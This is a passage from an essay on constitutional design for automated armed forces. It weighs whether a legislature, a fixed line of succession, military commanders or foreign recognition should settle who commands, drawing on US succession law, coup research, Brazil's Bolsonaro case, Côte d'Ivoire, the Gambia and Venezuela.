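The assembly would also need a way to check that the force will obey its vote. Otherwise, members would be relying on the executive's word that the software counts their signatures. Forethought observes that legislatures often lack the access and technical capacity to oversee military AI, much of which is secret, and proposes automatic reports of suspicious AI behaviour to bodies such as congressional committees. A vote that cancels an order also does not name a commander if the president is dead or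 no longer holds office. The force would need a way to identify its commander that works even if the members cannot meet.

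## The case for a fixed line of succession

A line of succession can settle who commands when no assembly or court can meet. The law lists offices in order, and the brigade's software stores the list with the name and key of each officeholder. If the presidency falls vacant, the brigade obeys the next eligible person on the list. Nobody has to hear evidence, count votes or judge who would do the job best. The rule is very easy to program, and testers could try it on every combination of survivors.

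The list is also public, so police chiefs, civil servants and allied governments can read it before it is needed and will expect orders from the person the brigade will obey. That gives even an obscure successor a fair chance of being accepted. Schmitt's complaint that a rule can't determine who decides looks weaker against a rule that is little more than a list of names.

### The American list

The US Constitution makes the vice president the first successor and lets Congress choose an "Officer" to act as president if neither can serve. Congress last did so in the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, whose current text appears in the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024). The Speaker of the House comes next, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, who by custom is the longest-serving senator of the majority party. Fifteen department heads follow,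 beginning with the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense, then the attorney general, and ending with the secretary of homeland security. A legislator must resign from Congress to act as president, and a cabinet member who takes the presidential oath thereby resigns as department head.

Congress has twice changed who follows the vice president in the line of succession. The first law, in 1792, named only the two legislative leaders, and an 1886 law replaced them with the cabinet. Harry Truman, who had no vice president after he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt, argued that a president should not appoint his own successor, and the 1947 Act put the legislators back ahead of the cabinet. Nobody below the vice president has ever had to take over, so the Act's ambiguities remain untested.

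*Is the Presidential Succession Law Constitutional?* (Amar and Amar, 1995) argues that legislators may not be in the presidential line of succession, because the Constitution's succession clause lets Congress name only an "Officer". The Constitution also forbids members of Congress to hold "any Office under the United States", which suggests that legislators are not officers. In 1798 the Senate rejected the idea that its own members were "civil Officers" open to impeachment. Early drafts of the succession clause said "Officer of the United States", and a committee on style later cut the last four words, apparently without intending to change the meaning.

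The Amars admit that the text is not conclusive, because the Constitution also has the House choose its Speaker "and other Officers". The Congress of 1792 thought legislators qualified, though the Amars attribute that to the rivalry between Thomas Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton, whose supporters did not want the other side's man next in line. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy who once agreed with the Amars has changed his mind. Another post there points out that if the question is still unsettled when a successor is needed, the Speaker and the secretary of state could both claim the presidency with respectable legal arguments. An automated force would then obey whichever of them its programmers had preferred.

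A second dispute concerns what lawyers call bumping. If the two legislative leaders are dead or unwilling and a cabinet member becomes acting president, the Act lets a Speaker or president pro tempore who qualifies later replace them. The Amars think this is unconstitutional, because the Constitution says that the chosen officer shall act until the disability ends or "a President shall be elected". Bumping also gives the House leverage over the acting president. The Contrarian's *Our Perilous Succession Process* describes how a Speaker could threaten to take over unless the acting president obeyed. With an automated force, a House majority could use this clause to change the commander by electing a new Speaker, which would bring a fixed list much closer to a rule of obeying the legislature.

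The status of acting secretaries is also unclear. The 1886 law admitted only secretaries whom the Senate had confirmed for that post, while the 1947 Act requires only that officers be appointed with the Senate's consent. The Continuity of Government Commission, a private body that two Washington think tanks sponsored after the attacks of 11 September 2001, interprets this in *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009) as admitting an acting secretary whom the Senate confirmed for a lower job. An acting secretary of state might then outrank the confirmed treasury secretary. The problem would be worst at an inauguration, when the old cabinet has usually just resigned and the Senate has not yet confirmed the new one. An attack on the ceremony could then hand the presidency to an acting secretary from the outgoing administration.

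The Commission wrote a scenario in which several of these defects combine. After an attack on the Capitol, the secretary of agriculture acts as president for thirteen hours, until the injured Speaker is well enough to displace him. Three days later the president recovers, takes the office back and collapses. The Speaker and the secretary can't return, because both gave up their posts to serve. An undersecretary of state takes over, followed by a newly appointed senator whom the refilled Senate elects as president pro tempore. The presidency changes hands five times in about a week. Meanwhile, a handful of surviving House members consider electing their own Speaker, who would also have a claim.

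Most of these problems can be fixed. The Commission recommended taking legislators and acting secretaries off the list, or at least abolishing bumping. It also wanted a special election if the presidency and vice presidency both fell vacant in the first half of a term. Everyone on the current list lives and works in Washington, where one weapon could kill them all, so the Commission proposed four or five new posts for experienced people elsewhere in the country. A renewed commission later proposed a simpler list, with only cabinet members after the vice president, according to Election Law Blog. One of its members wrote in Washington Monthly that its succession report came out "to little fanfare". Congress has left the 1947 order in place, so anyone who encoded the American list today would have to settle these disputes privately or leave them unresolved in the software.

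### What an attacker gains from a public list

In July 1881 Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield in a Washington railway station. The Continuity of Government Commission quotes him as announcing, "I am a Stalwart, and Arthur will be President." The Stalwarts were a Republican faction. Garfield belonged to their rivals and had chosen a Stalwart, Chester Arthur, as vice president to keep the party together. Arthur had nothing to do with the shooting, but Guiteau could tell from the line of succession that killing Garfield would make a Stalwart president.

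A list creates this incentive whenever the next person would govern differently. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. If they choose leaders from their own party, as majorities normally do, the US line of succession will run from a Republican president and vice president to two Democrats and then back to the president's cabinet. Two deaths, or one while the vice presidency is vacant, could then give the presidency to the party that lost the election. In 1995, the Republican Newt Gingrich was next in line after the Democrats Bill Clinton and Al Gore. The Amars objected then, and in a later column for FindLaw they insisted that the objection applies to both parties.

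People can also exploit a line of succession without violence. In 1868, with no vice president in office, the Senate came within one vote of removing President Andrew Johnson. Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore, was next in line and voted to convict, having apparently already picked his cabinet. In 1973 some Democrats urged Speaker Carl Albert to delay confirming Gerald Ford as vice president, so that Albert would become president if Congress removed Richard Nixon. Albert refused. A year later Congress took 121 days to confirm Nelson Rockefeller as Ford's vice president. Amar and Amar accept that Rockefeller's finances raised real questions but note that Albert was next in line throughout the delay.

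Some heirs have been too reluctant to take power, so these cases don't show that heirs usually grab it. Feerick notes in *Presidential Succession* that Arthur would not take charge while Garfield lay dying, and that Vice President Thomas Marshall would not do so after Woodrow Wilson's stroke. But with human forces, an heir who has come to power through a suspicious death has to win over officers who may refuse to follow him. An automated force that obeyed the list would be under his command as soon as the software moved to the next name.

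A cabinet-only list would give an assassin less to gain, since the successor would come from the same administration. It would also let the president choose everyone on the list and dismiss any of them. A president planning a self-coup could fill the line with people who would continue it, so removing him would change little. Truman's objection is therefore stronger for automated armies than it was in 1947. The Senate's power to confirm secretaries helps somewhat, provided the list excludes acting secretaries.

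### Evidence from monarchs, dictators and assassinations

In 1952, the political scientist John Herz described the problem a dictator faces in deciding whether to name a successor. If he names no one, his supporters expect a fight when he dies and may start it early. If he names someone, he gives that person a motive to remove him and growing means to do it. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son largely solves this problem, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait.

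In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
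| Election, usually by nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state, because secure kings might simply have been the ones able to impose inheritance by their sons. In the twelve states that changed their succession rule, the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under eldest-son inheritance than under election. Their data also suggest that an heir close to the ruler's age is more dangerous than having no clear heir. Kings succeeded by their brothers were at least four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as kings succeeded by their sons. That comparison is weaker, because a king's overthrow may have kept his son from inheriting.

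A clear heir also seems to have made the handover safer. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) covers monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. It concentrates on rulers who died naturally, because plotters did not choose when those rulers died. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but wars of succession declined sharply once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

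The findings for modern dictatorships are more contested. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein reported in *Countering Coups* (2017) that leaders with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, because ambitious insiders had more to gain by waiting. They used a statistical method meant to rule out the possibility that dictators who are already safe are more likely to adopt such rules. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, thinks that possibility remains open. Sharman estimated the risk of a coup for about 2,400 country-years in 103 countries and found that dictatorships were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. When coup risk was ten percentage points higher, the chance of having a vice president was roughly four to five and a half points lower. Sharman's measure covers only vice presidents, so the finding doesn't refute Frantz and Stein,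 but it makes their result less secure.

Dictatorships may also need a fixed line of succession less than one would expect. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. It reports that the regime was still in place the following year in 87 per cent of cases.

Evidence from assassinations is more relevant to sudden vacancies. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared attempts since 1875 that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that once an attacker has fired, luck largely decides whether the leader lives. Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely. Killing a democratic leader had no clear effect on the country's institutions, as one would hope where succession is orderly. But even if a democracy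 survives, an assassination can still put another party in government, which is what an assassin like Guiteau wants. According to Sharman's summary, Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn (2008) found less unrest after assassinations where succession rules existed.

This is decent evidence that a known successor calms people down, but it may not carry over to a democracy with an automated army. A medieval heir was usually the king's son and could wait decades for the throne. A Speaker can be the president's chief opponent and may lose the post at the next election, which gives him more reason to hasten the succession. But democratic terms end, so an opposition that expects to win the next election has less to gain from killing the president than a prince had from killing a healthy father.

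Automation also changes why a fixed line of succession works. Nobles rallied to the eldest son because each expected the others to do the same, and a list still creates that expectation among police and civil servants. Machines that must obey the next person on the list will do so whatever others are expected to do. Within the army, a list may therefore bring less of the benefit found in these studies, while the heir gains more by removing the ruler.

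### Whether the office is vacant

In the invented case, the speaker says the presidency passed to her at midnight. A list can confirm that she is next in line if there is no vice president, but it can't show that anything happened at midnight to make her president. The president may agree that she is his lawful successor but reply that he is still alive and in office.

The 1947 Act applies after a death, resignation, removal, inability or failure to qualify, and somebody has to establish that one of these has occurred. Even a death can be uncertain for some hours. After John F. Kennedy's assassination, rumours spread that Vice President Lyndon Johnson had also died or had suffered a heart attack. A resignation letter may be forged, as Zelaya said his was in Honduras. Failure to qualify depends on who won the election, and Americans did not know who had won in 1876 until two days before the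 inauguration. It is harder still to establish whether a living president is fit to serve. A president can also keep claiming the office from a foreign jail, as Venezuela's did in January 2026.

An automated force would apply the line of succession by reading one database entry that marks the presidency as occupied or vacant. Whoever can change that entry can change the commander, so even with a fixed list, someone must still decide which institution controls the entry. A plotter who is next in line could take command without killing the president by getting the software to accept a false report of the president's death.

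A system could avoid relying on anyone's report by passing command on whenever the president fails to sign in for six hours, but a plotter could then trigger the succession by cutting the president's communications. Requiring a certificate from a court or a panel of doctors prevents this, but it brings back the delays and the risk of capture that the list was supposed to avoid. The certifiers should at least not be on the list themselves, because they could gain command by certifying a vacancy, the same conflict of interest that the Amars object to in Wade's vote. They also need deputies in other cities, because if the certifiers die with the president and nobody can replace them, the entry still reads "occupied" and the brigade keeps following the dead president's orders.

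## The case for leaving the decision to the armed forces

One argument for letting the armed forces decide is that senior officers would notice if the president had died. They work at many bases and have their own communications, so they are harder to round up than nine judges or three hundred legislators. The chiefs of the army, navy and air force would confer, and the brigade outside the parliament would follow whichever claimant they backed. Supporters can say that giving the armed forces this role only puts into law what already happens when a constitution fails. Brazilians have argued about the idea for two centuries, under the name of the moderating power.

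### From a neutral king to a political army

Benjamin Constant, whose idea of a neutral power Schmitt later adapted, was writing about kings. Continentino and Figueiredo (2026), in *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas*, explain that he wanted ministers to run the executive and the king to hold a separate power, which he would use in serious crises to restore the balance between the branches. Constant thought a constitutional monarchy would become a despotism if the head of the executive also held the neutral power.

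Emperor Pedro I ignored this condition in the constitution he imposed on Brazil in 1824. It made him head of the executive and gave him a "moderating power" to dissolve the elected chamber, dismiss ministers and suspend judges. Frei Caneca, a Carmelite friar, called this power the master key to the nation's oppression. A firing squad shot him in January 1825, after a failed revolt against the emperor.

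Brazil's army overthrew the monarchy in 1889, and no later constitution mentioned a moderating power. But the political scientist Alfred Stepan argued in *The Military in Politics* (1971) that between 1945 and 1964 soldiers had taken over the role in practice. When a president and his opponents reached a deadlock, civilian politicians appealed to the officers, who might remove the president but would then hand power to other civilians. Stepan read newspaper editorials from before each coup attempt and found that coups tended to succeed when the press had turned against the president and accepted the military's right to step in. In 1964 the officers removed President João Goulart and stayed in power for 21 years. Stepan thought they had come to doubt that civilians could govern and to believe that they themselves could. The earlier pattern had depended on officers not wanting to rule, which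 the constitution could not guarantee.

### The "democratic coup"

The best argument for military arbitration concerns dictatorships, where the ruler may control the courts and parliament. In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat*, Varol (2012) objected that legal scholars treated every coup as an attack on democracy. He described coups in which a respected military responds to sustained protest, removes an authoritarian ruler who refuses to leave, soon holds free elections and hands power to the winners. His examples were Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Egypt in 2011. As Partlett summarises the argument, a self-interested military might help such a transition along in order to preserve its own position.

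Niger's history gives reasons both to trust the armed forces with this decision and to doubt them. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja dissolved the National Assembly and extended his rule by three years. Soldiers arrested him in February 2010, crowds celebrated, and an opposition leader won free elections the next year. A coup in 1999 had also led to elections. But coups in 1974 and 1996 produced dictatorships, and in 2023 the presidential guard overthrew an elected president.

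Varol's definition of a democratic coup depends on elections held afterward, so no one can use it to decide what to do during the coup. In Egypt, the army removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then removed his elected successor two years later and stayed in power. Varol himself asked whether the second coup counted as democratic.

*Good coup, bad coup* (2015), a post on the researchers' blog Predictive Heuristics, looked at how democratic countries were two years after 227 successful coups. The most common result, in 41 per cent of cases, was no change. Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, point out that the vast majority of coups happen outside democracies, so most of these countries had little democracy to lose. They concluded that coups make democratisation more likely. They thought even a failed attempt might help by warning a dictator that the army's support is slipping.

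Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, in *Are coups good for democracy?*, are more sceptical. In their data on 285 dictatorships, 14 per cent of successful coups between 1950 and 1989 led to democracy within two years, compared with 40 per cent between 1990 and 2015. Even in the later period, half of the coups installed a new dictatorship. When they compared years within the same regime, they found no statistically significant link between coups and democracy, but a robust one between coups and new dictatorships. Michael Miller objected that the result depended on comparing years within one regime rather than within one country, and Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied that their appendix had already reported this. They also examined 49 coup attempts since 1989 and found only one after which government forces killed fewer civilians than in the year before.

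Popular protest seems to matter, since coups that coincide with mass mobilisation more often lead towards democracy. The latest African cases are discouraging, though. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven coups on the continent between 2020 and 2025, many cheered by street crowds. In their reading, people want generals to remove bad leaders and then return to barracks, but the generals often want to stay in power. The leaders of the coups in Gabon and Guinea both won presidential elections in 2025. Guinea-Bissau's new junta promised to leave within a year, but allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Coup* calls such timetables "increasingly symbolic rather than binding".

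The statistical dispute is about coups against dictators, so it matters less for disputed commands. A democracy with two claimants to the presidency has much more to lose than a dictatorship. Even the most favourable figure, a 40% chance of being a democracy within two years, would be terrible odds for a country that is already a democracy.

### Article 142

Brazil adopted its present constitution in 1988, three years after the generals gave up power. The generals lobbied hard over Article 142, which defines the role of the armed forces. According to Continentino and Figueiredo, the legislator who drafted it admitted that three army colonels had helped him and that part of the text had reached him already written. The article puts the armed forces under the president's "supreme authority" and requires them to defend the country, guarantee the constitutional powers (the three branches of government)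 and, if any branch asks, guarantee law and order.

Some lawyers read these words as granting a moderating power, which meant that a president who thought the Supreme Court had exceeded its authority could call on the army to restore the balance. According to Brasil de Fato, President Jair Bolsonaro told his ministers in April 2020 that everybody wanted to enforce Article 142. After he lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, his supporters camped outside army bases to demand intervention. On 8 January 2023 a crowd of them ransacked the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court.

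In April 2024 all eleven Supreme Court justices rejected this reading, Semafor reported. Justice Luiz Fux, who wrote the leading opinion, argued that a moderator must be separate from the branches it moderates, whereas the armed forces answer to the president (Fux 2024). Making them the moderator would turn the executive into a "superpower" above the other branches, which was Constant's objection to combining the roles of moderator and executive. In Fux's view, guaranteeing the constitutional powers means protecting all three from threats such as an armed revolt, and never helping one against another. The president's authority is supreme over other military authorities but not over the constitution.

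Fux also relied on Article 102, which expressly makes the Supreme Court the constitution's guardian. Article 142 does not mention settling disputes between branches, though a supporter of Bolsonaro could fairly complain that judges had ruled in their own favour.

### The commanders who refused

By then police had questioned officers who had faced this choice. In the last weeks of his term, Bolsonaro showed the heads of the services a draft decree for a state of siege. Two of them testified that they asked the defence minister whether the decree would stop Lula from taking office, according to the Buenos Aires Herald. The minister did not answer, and they refused to consider the text. According to Brazil Reports, the army chief, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, said he had warned Bolsonaro that the plan could lead to criminal charges. He also said that the navy chief, Admiral Almir Garnier,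 had offered his men.

The air force chief, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, told police that a coup attempt might well have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed, DW reports. He also recalled that Bolsonaro became "scared" when he saw how little military support he had, according to The Brazilian Report (2024). In court in June 2025, Bolsonaro admitted discussing exceptional measures with military leaders but denied ever intending a coup, according to The Brazilian Report's *One step closer to Bolsonaro’s coup trial*.

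In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one, with Fux dissenting, and sentenced him to 27 years. Garnier received 24 years.

This case doesn't support making the armed forces the arbiter, even if soldiers saved democracy, as people sometimes say. Freire Gomes and Baptista accepted the result that the electoral court had certified and refused to help overturn it, rather than judging between Bolsonaro's claim and Lula's themselves. The one service chief who was willing to take sides offered troops to Bolsonaro, who had lost. WSWS (2025), a socialist outlet hostile to the army, disputes that the soldiers saved democracy, and reports that Freire Gomes and Baptista contradicted each other in court over whether Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest Bolsonaro. Neither man is known to have reported the meetings before police questioned him.

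The threat of prosecution seems to have mattered too, but it may now be weaker. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold a law that could shorten Bolsonaro's sentence, which he is serving at home. The law could also help more than 450 people jailed after the riots, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). A general who receives a similar decree in ten years may consider these reductions as well as the convictions.

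### Why officers watch each other

Baptista thought the outcome had depended on one general. That fits the theory of coups that the political scientist Naunihal Singh set out in *Seizing Power* (2014), drawing largely on Ghana. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, and doubts that it works like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Officers mostly want to avoid killing fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A plotter therefore has to make success look certain, which is why plotters try to seize the radio station and claim in their broadcasts that the senior generals support them.

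Davidson described to Filan a tactic from Singh's book. The plotter calls the top commanders to a meeting and announces that a coup is under way and that everyone in the room has agreed to it. Nobody wants to be the first to object, and each takes the others' silence for consent. A small part of an army can defeat the rest this way, even if most officers prefer the old government, because they don't know that the others prefer it too.

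If Singh is right that soldiers back the claimant they expect other soldiers to back, an army's choice between two claimants is weak evidence of which has the better legal case. It may only show who broadcast a claim first. The same guessing about what other soldiers will do also helps to keep settled democracies free of military coups.

### What automation removes

Vehicles that act on signed orders do so regardless of what other vehicles are expected to do, and a false broadcast would not affect them. A colonel with a tenth of the army could no longer bluff his way to power, unless he had tampered with the software beforehand. If the forces obeyed an outside arbiter, even the entire general staff could not stage a coup, because they would have no soldiers. In a country with Brazil's history, or Niger's, this may be the best reason to automate. But automation also takes away the officers'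 ability to stop a president. If Freire Gomes did threaten to arrest Bolsonaro, the threat was credible because he commanded an army.

Automation would also remove several obstacles that slow down an unlawful order, including officers who refuse to carry it out. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* notes that American enlisted personnel swear to obey the president's orders, whereas officers swear only to support the Constitution and carry out their duties. The article calls officers "constitutional circuit breakers", who are supposed to stop an illegal order before it reaches the ranks. An order sent directly from the president's office to a brigade's software would bypass them.

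Seizing power with a human army also takes time and discussion. Bolsonaro's plan went through at least three meetings, and each person he consulted was a possible witness. Police found the draft decree on the computer of an aide, Mauro Cid, who then made a plea bargain. A leader who needs many helpers also has to give them a justification they can accept. Davidson thinks this limits how openly anyone can grab power. A fully automated force would remove that limit.

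Engineers could restore some of these checks. They could program a waiting period before any deployment at home, send automatic reports to legislators, or require several signatures. Individual refusal would be the hardest to imitate. In a human army, a few soldiers can refuse and give the rest a reason to reconsider, but vehicles running the same model would probably all act alike. Commanders in Seoul in 2024 didn't need to agree on a common position before some of them began to stall.

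### A check or a junta

A government might therefore automate its army but keep, say, two hundred officers who must approve any use of force at home. Singh's theory suggests that such a group would be fragile. A plotter facing thousands of officers has to spread a bluff from base to base, but could address two hundred in one hall. The officers would also be easy to replace. Brazil's president appoints the service chiefs, so Bolsonaro could at least have tried to install a more willing general. A president with only two hundred posts to fill could replace every officer in a week.

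The officers might also realise how strong they were. Past juntas needed soldiers, and soldiers have families who suffer under bad government. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that returned power to civilians after discontent spread through society. Two hundred officers in charge of an automated army could withstand much more discontent.

Governments that fear their own armies often create a second force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police. Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025), in *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, call this counterbalancing. It makes a coup harder to coordinate and leaves a force able to resist one, but it can also turn a coup into a civil war. A milder version would divide the two hundred officers among services with separate chains of command and promotion boards, so that no single superior could summon or dismiss them all.

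The officers' powers would matter more than their number. If they could only refuse a deployment at home, they couldn't install anybody as president, though they could leave a lawful president without troops during a real insurrection. If they could also tell the forces whom to obey, they could take power as a junta whenever they chose. The two Brazilian commanders used only the power to refuse, which was enough because Bolsonaro needed their cooperation. In the invented case, the vehicles may already be blocking the roads when the officers object, and the president would then need nothing more from them.

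## The case for following international recognition

The main argument for letting outsiders settle a disputed command is that a president who can dismiss generals, pack a court or lock out a legislature has no such power over foreign governments. The brigade outside the parliament would store a list of foreign governments and international bodies, each with its own key, and would obey whichever claimant most of them had recognised. A domestic plotter would have to deceive or bribe officials in dozens of capitals. Many of those governments also have embassies, election observers and spies in the country, so they needn't rely on what the claimants tell them.

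### How states choose whom to treat as a government

The traditional test is effective control, which treats whoever actually governs the territory as the government. In 1951 the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told parliament that a new regime qualified if it controlled most of the country and seemed likely to remain in control, whether or not Britain approved of it. The UK Supreme Court quoted his statement in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021), a case about two rival presidents.

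The best-known ruling on effective control concerns Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew the president in January 1917 and governed under a new constitution until August 1919. The restored government later annulled his contracts, including a British company's oil concession, and Britain objected. Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had taken power in breach of the constitution, and that Britain could hardly rely on his acts when it had never recognised him. The two countries asked William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, to arbitrate. Taft (1923), in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims*, relied on the principle that foreign powers deal with whatever government exists, once it looks permanent and the people acquiesce in it. He held that Tinoco's had been such a government, even though it was unconstitutional. (The British claims largely failed anyway, for other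 reasons.)

Taft treated other countries' refusal to recognise Tinoco as evidence about whether he had been in control, but gave it less weight where they had objected to how he came to power. New Jurist's *The Cracks of Peaceful Regime Change* also notes this distinction.

Some governments prefer not to say whether they recognize another government. In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, complained that recognition let foreigners pass judgment on a country's government. Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico would simply keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them. Britain adopted a similar policy in 1980 because people kept mistaking its recognition of a regime for approval.

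A newer view is that a government needs democratic title, meaning it won power in a fair election. Cerna (2015), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Respect for Human Rights*, argues that this requirement has replaced effective control, and cites treaties that commit American, European and African states to democracy. Cerna was answering Erika de Wet, who had concluded from state practice, mainly in Africa, that no such customary rule had emerged. Gathii, in *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments*, records six replies to de Wet, at least one of which agreed that control of territory still comes first.

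Among the criteria for recognizing a government, only democratic title, meaning a democratic claim to office, could guide an automated force. Effective control is circular here, as the effectiveness test was in the courts' coup cases, because whoever the force obeys gains control by being obeyed. Under the Estrada doctrine, foreign governments issue no statements of recognition, so the force would have none to follow. Democratic title at least avoids the circularity, though governments apply it unevenly.

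### Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11

Côte d'Ivoire had agreed to let an outsider judge its elections before its crisis began. A 2002 rebellion had split the country in two, and in a 2005 peace agreement the parties asked the United Nations to help with the next elections. In 2007 the Security Council instructed the UN's envoy to certify each stage of the vote. By 2010 the envoy was Choi Young-jin, a South Korean diplomat.

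The run-off on 28 November 2010 was between President Laurent Gbagbo, whose support was strongest in the south, and Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister popular in the north. The electoral commission had three days to announce provisional results. Its members were divided, and security forces surrounded its headquarters from 30 November. On 2 December the commission's president announced the result from a hotel. That evening the head of the Constitutional Council, an ally of Gbagbo's, declared the announcement void because it was late. The next day the Council cancelled the vote in parts of the north and named Gbagbo the winner.

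| Body | Ouattara | Gbagbo | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral commission, 2 December | 54.10% | 45.90% | over 81% |
| Constitutional Council, 3 December | 48.55% | 51.45% | 71.28% |

In his *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*, Choi (2010) concluded the same day that Ouattara had won. His own staff had examined the tally sheets, and he reported that Ouattara would still have won if every complaint from Gbagbo's side had been upheld. Choi later explained that he had used three methods of his own and had disregarded the results from both Ivorian bodies.

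Gbagbo had a legal argument, because the constitution gave the Council the final decision on election results and Choi, a foreign official, was overruling it. Choi answered that the Ivorian government had accepted his role as certifier. The Council's position was also weak, because the electoral law required it to order a new vote if it found serious fraud and did not permit it to cancel enough votes to reverse the result.

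Both men took the oath of office. The African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and the Security Council backed Ouattara, and the regional central bank recognised his right to sign for the state's money. But the army's commanders stayed with Gbagbo. Ouattara spent four months in the hotel under UN guard while Gbagbo's troops blockaded it. In late March former rebels fighting for Ouattara swept south, and in April UN and French helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons. Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo on 11 April 2011. About 3,000 people had died, including hundreds killed by Ouattara's side in the west. In May the Constitutional Council reversed itself and declared Ouattara the winner.

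An automated army that obeyed the UN's certificate would have changed sides five days after the vote, and most of those who died might have lived, whereas one that obeyed the president or the Council would have fought for the loser. This is probably the best example in favor of an outside arbiter. But Choi had advantages that foreign governments rarely have. The Ivorian parties had agreed to his role in advance, he was deciding a factual question about votes, and his staff had the tally sheets.

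### The Gambia, 2017

The Gambia had no such mandate. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a coup in 1994, lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and conceded on television. A week later he rejected the result, citing errors in the count. The Supreme Court had too few judges to hear his challenge. The legislature, which his party controlled, extended his term by three months just before it was due to end.

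Barrow took the oath on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in neighbouring Senegal. The Security Council unanimously backed him that day, and ECOWAS troops crossed the border. The head of the Gambian army had pledged loyalty to Jammeh but now said his soldiers would not fight. Jammeh flew into exile two days later.

In the Gambia, President Jammeh and the legislature both gave the wrong answer, and the court gave none. Nearly all foreign governments gave the right one. But they succeeded so quickly partly because Senegal surrounds the Gambia on land and has a far larger army. The Gambian soldiers could also see that they would lose, whereas an automated army ordered to obey Jammeh might have fought anyway.

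### Venezuela, 2019 to 2026

Outsiders agreed much less about Venezuela. President Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in a 2018 election that Britain called deeply flawed, and began a second term on 10 January 2019. Five days later the opposition-led National Assembly announced that he had usurped the presidency and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was interim president.

The Assembly relied on Article 233 of the constitution, which puts the Assembly's president in charge if a president-elect becomes permanently unavailable before taking office. Guaidó's supporters reasoned that a fraudulent election had produced no president-elect, so the office was vacant. But the article's list of causes of permanent absence, such as death, resignation and incapacity, does not include a fraudulent election. The article also requires a new election within 30 days, which Guaidó had no means of holding.

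The United States recognised Guaidó on 23 January. Britain and other European states gave Maduro eight days to call an election and then recognised Guaidó too. More than fifty governments eventually recognised Guaidó, while Russia, China, Cuba and Turkey stood by Maduro. Venezuela's generals also stood by Maduro, and Guaidó never controlled the country. Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London.

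Recognition did matter for property abroad. The Bank of England held Venezuelan gold worth about $1.95 billion, and rival boards appointed by Maduro and Guaidó each claimed the right to give instructions about it. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might have recognised Guaidó as the person entitled to be president while still treating Maduro as president in practice. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. Under its "one voice" principle, judges must accept the British government's statement about who a foreign head of state is, so for English courts Maduro was not president for any purpose. The judges made no finding about who governed Venezuela. They sent the case back to a lower court to decide what effect to give rulings against Guaidó by Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, which Maduro's allies controlled. According to the Supreme Court's own summary, English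 courts could not give effect to those rulings so far as they assumed that Guaidó was not president. The lower court found for Guaidó's board in 2022.

At the end of that year the opposition abolished Guaidó's interim presidency. The United States continued to recognise the Assembly elected in 2015 long after its term had ended. It then recognised the exiled Edmundo González as the winner of the 2024 presidential election (Opinio Juris, *Venezuela Beyond the Use of Force and Maduro’s Immunity*, 2026), though Maduro had commanded the army throughout.

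On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for the time being. Within hours the Supreme Tribunal ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over the president's powers. The defence minister endorsed the ruling on television the next day, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuelan military recognises Maduro's VP Delcy Rodríguez as acting president* (2026). Rodríguez took the oath on 5 January.

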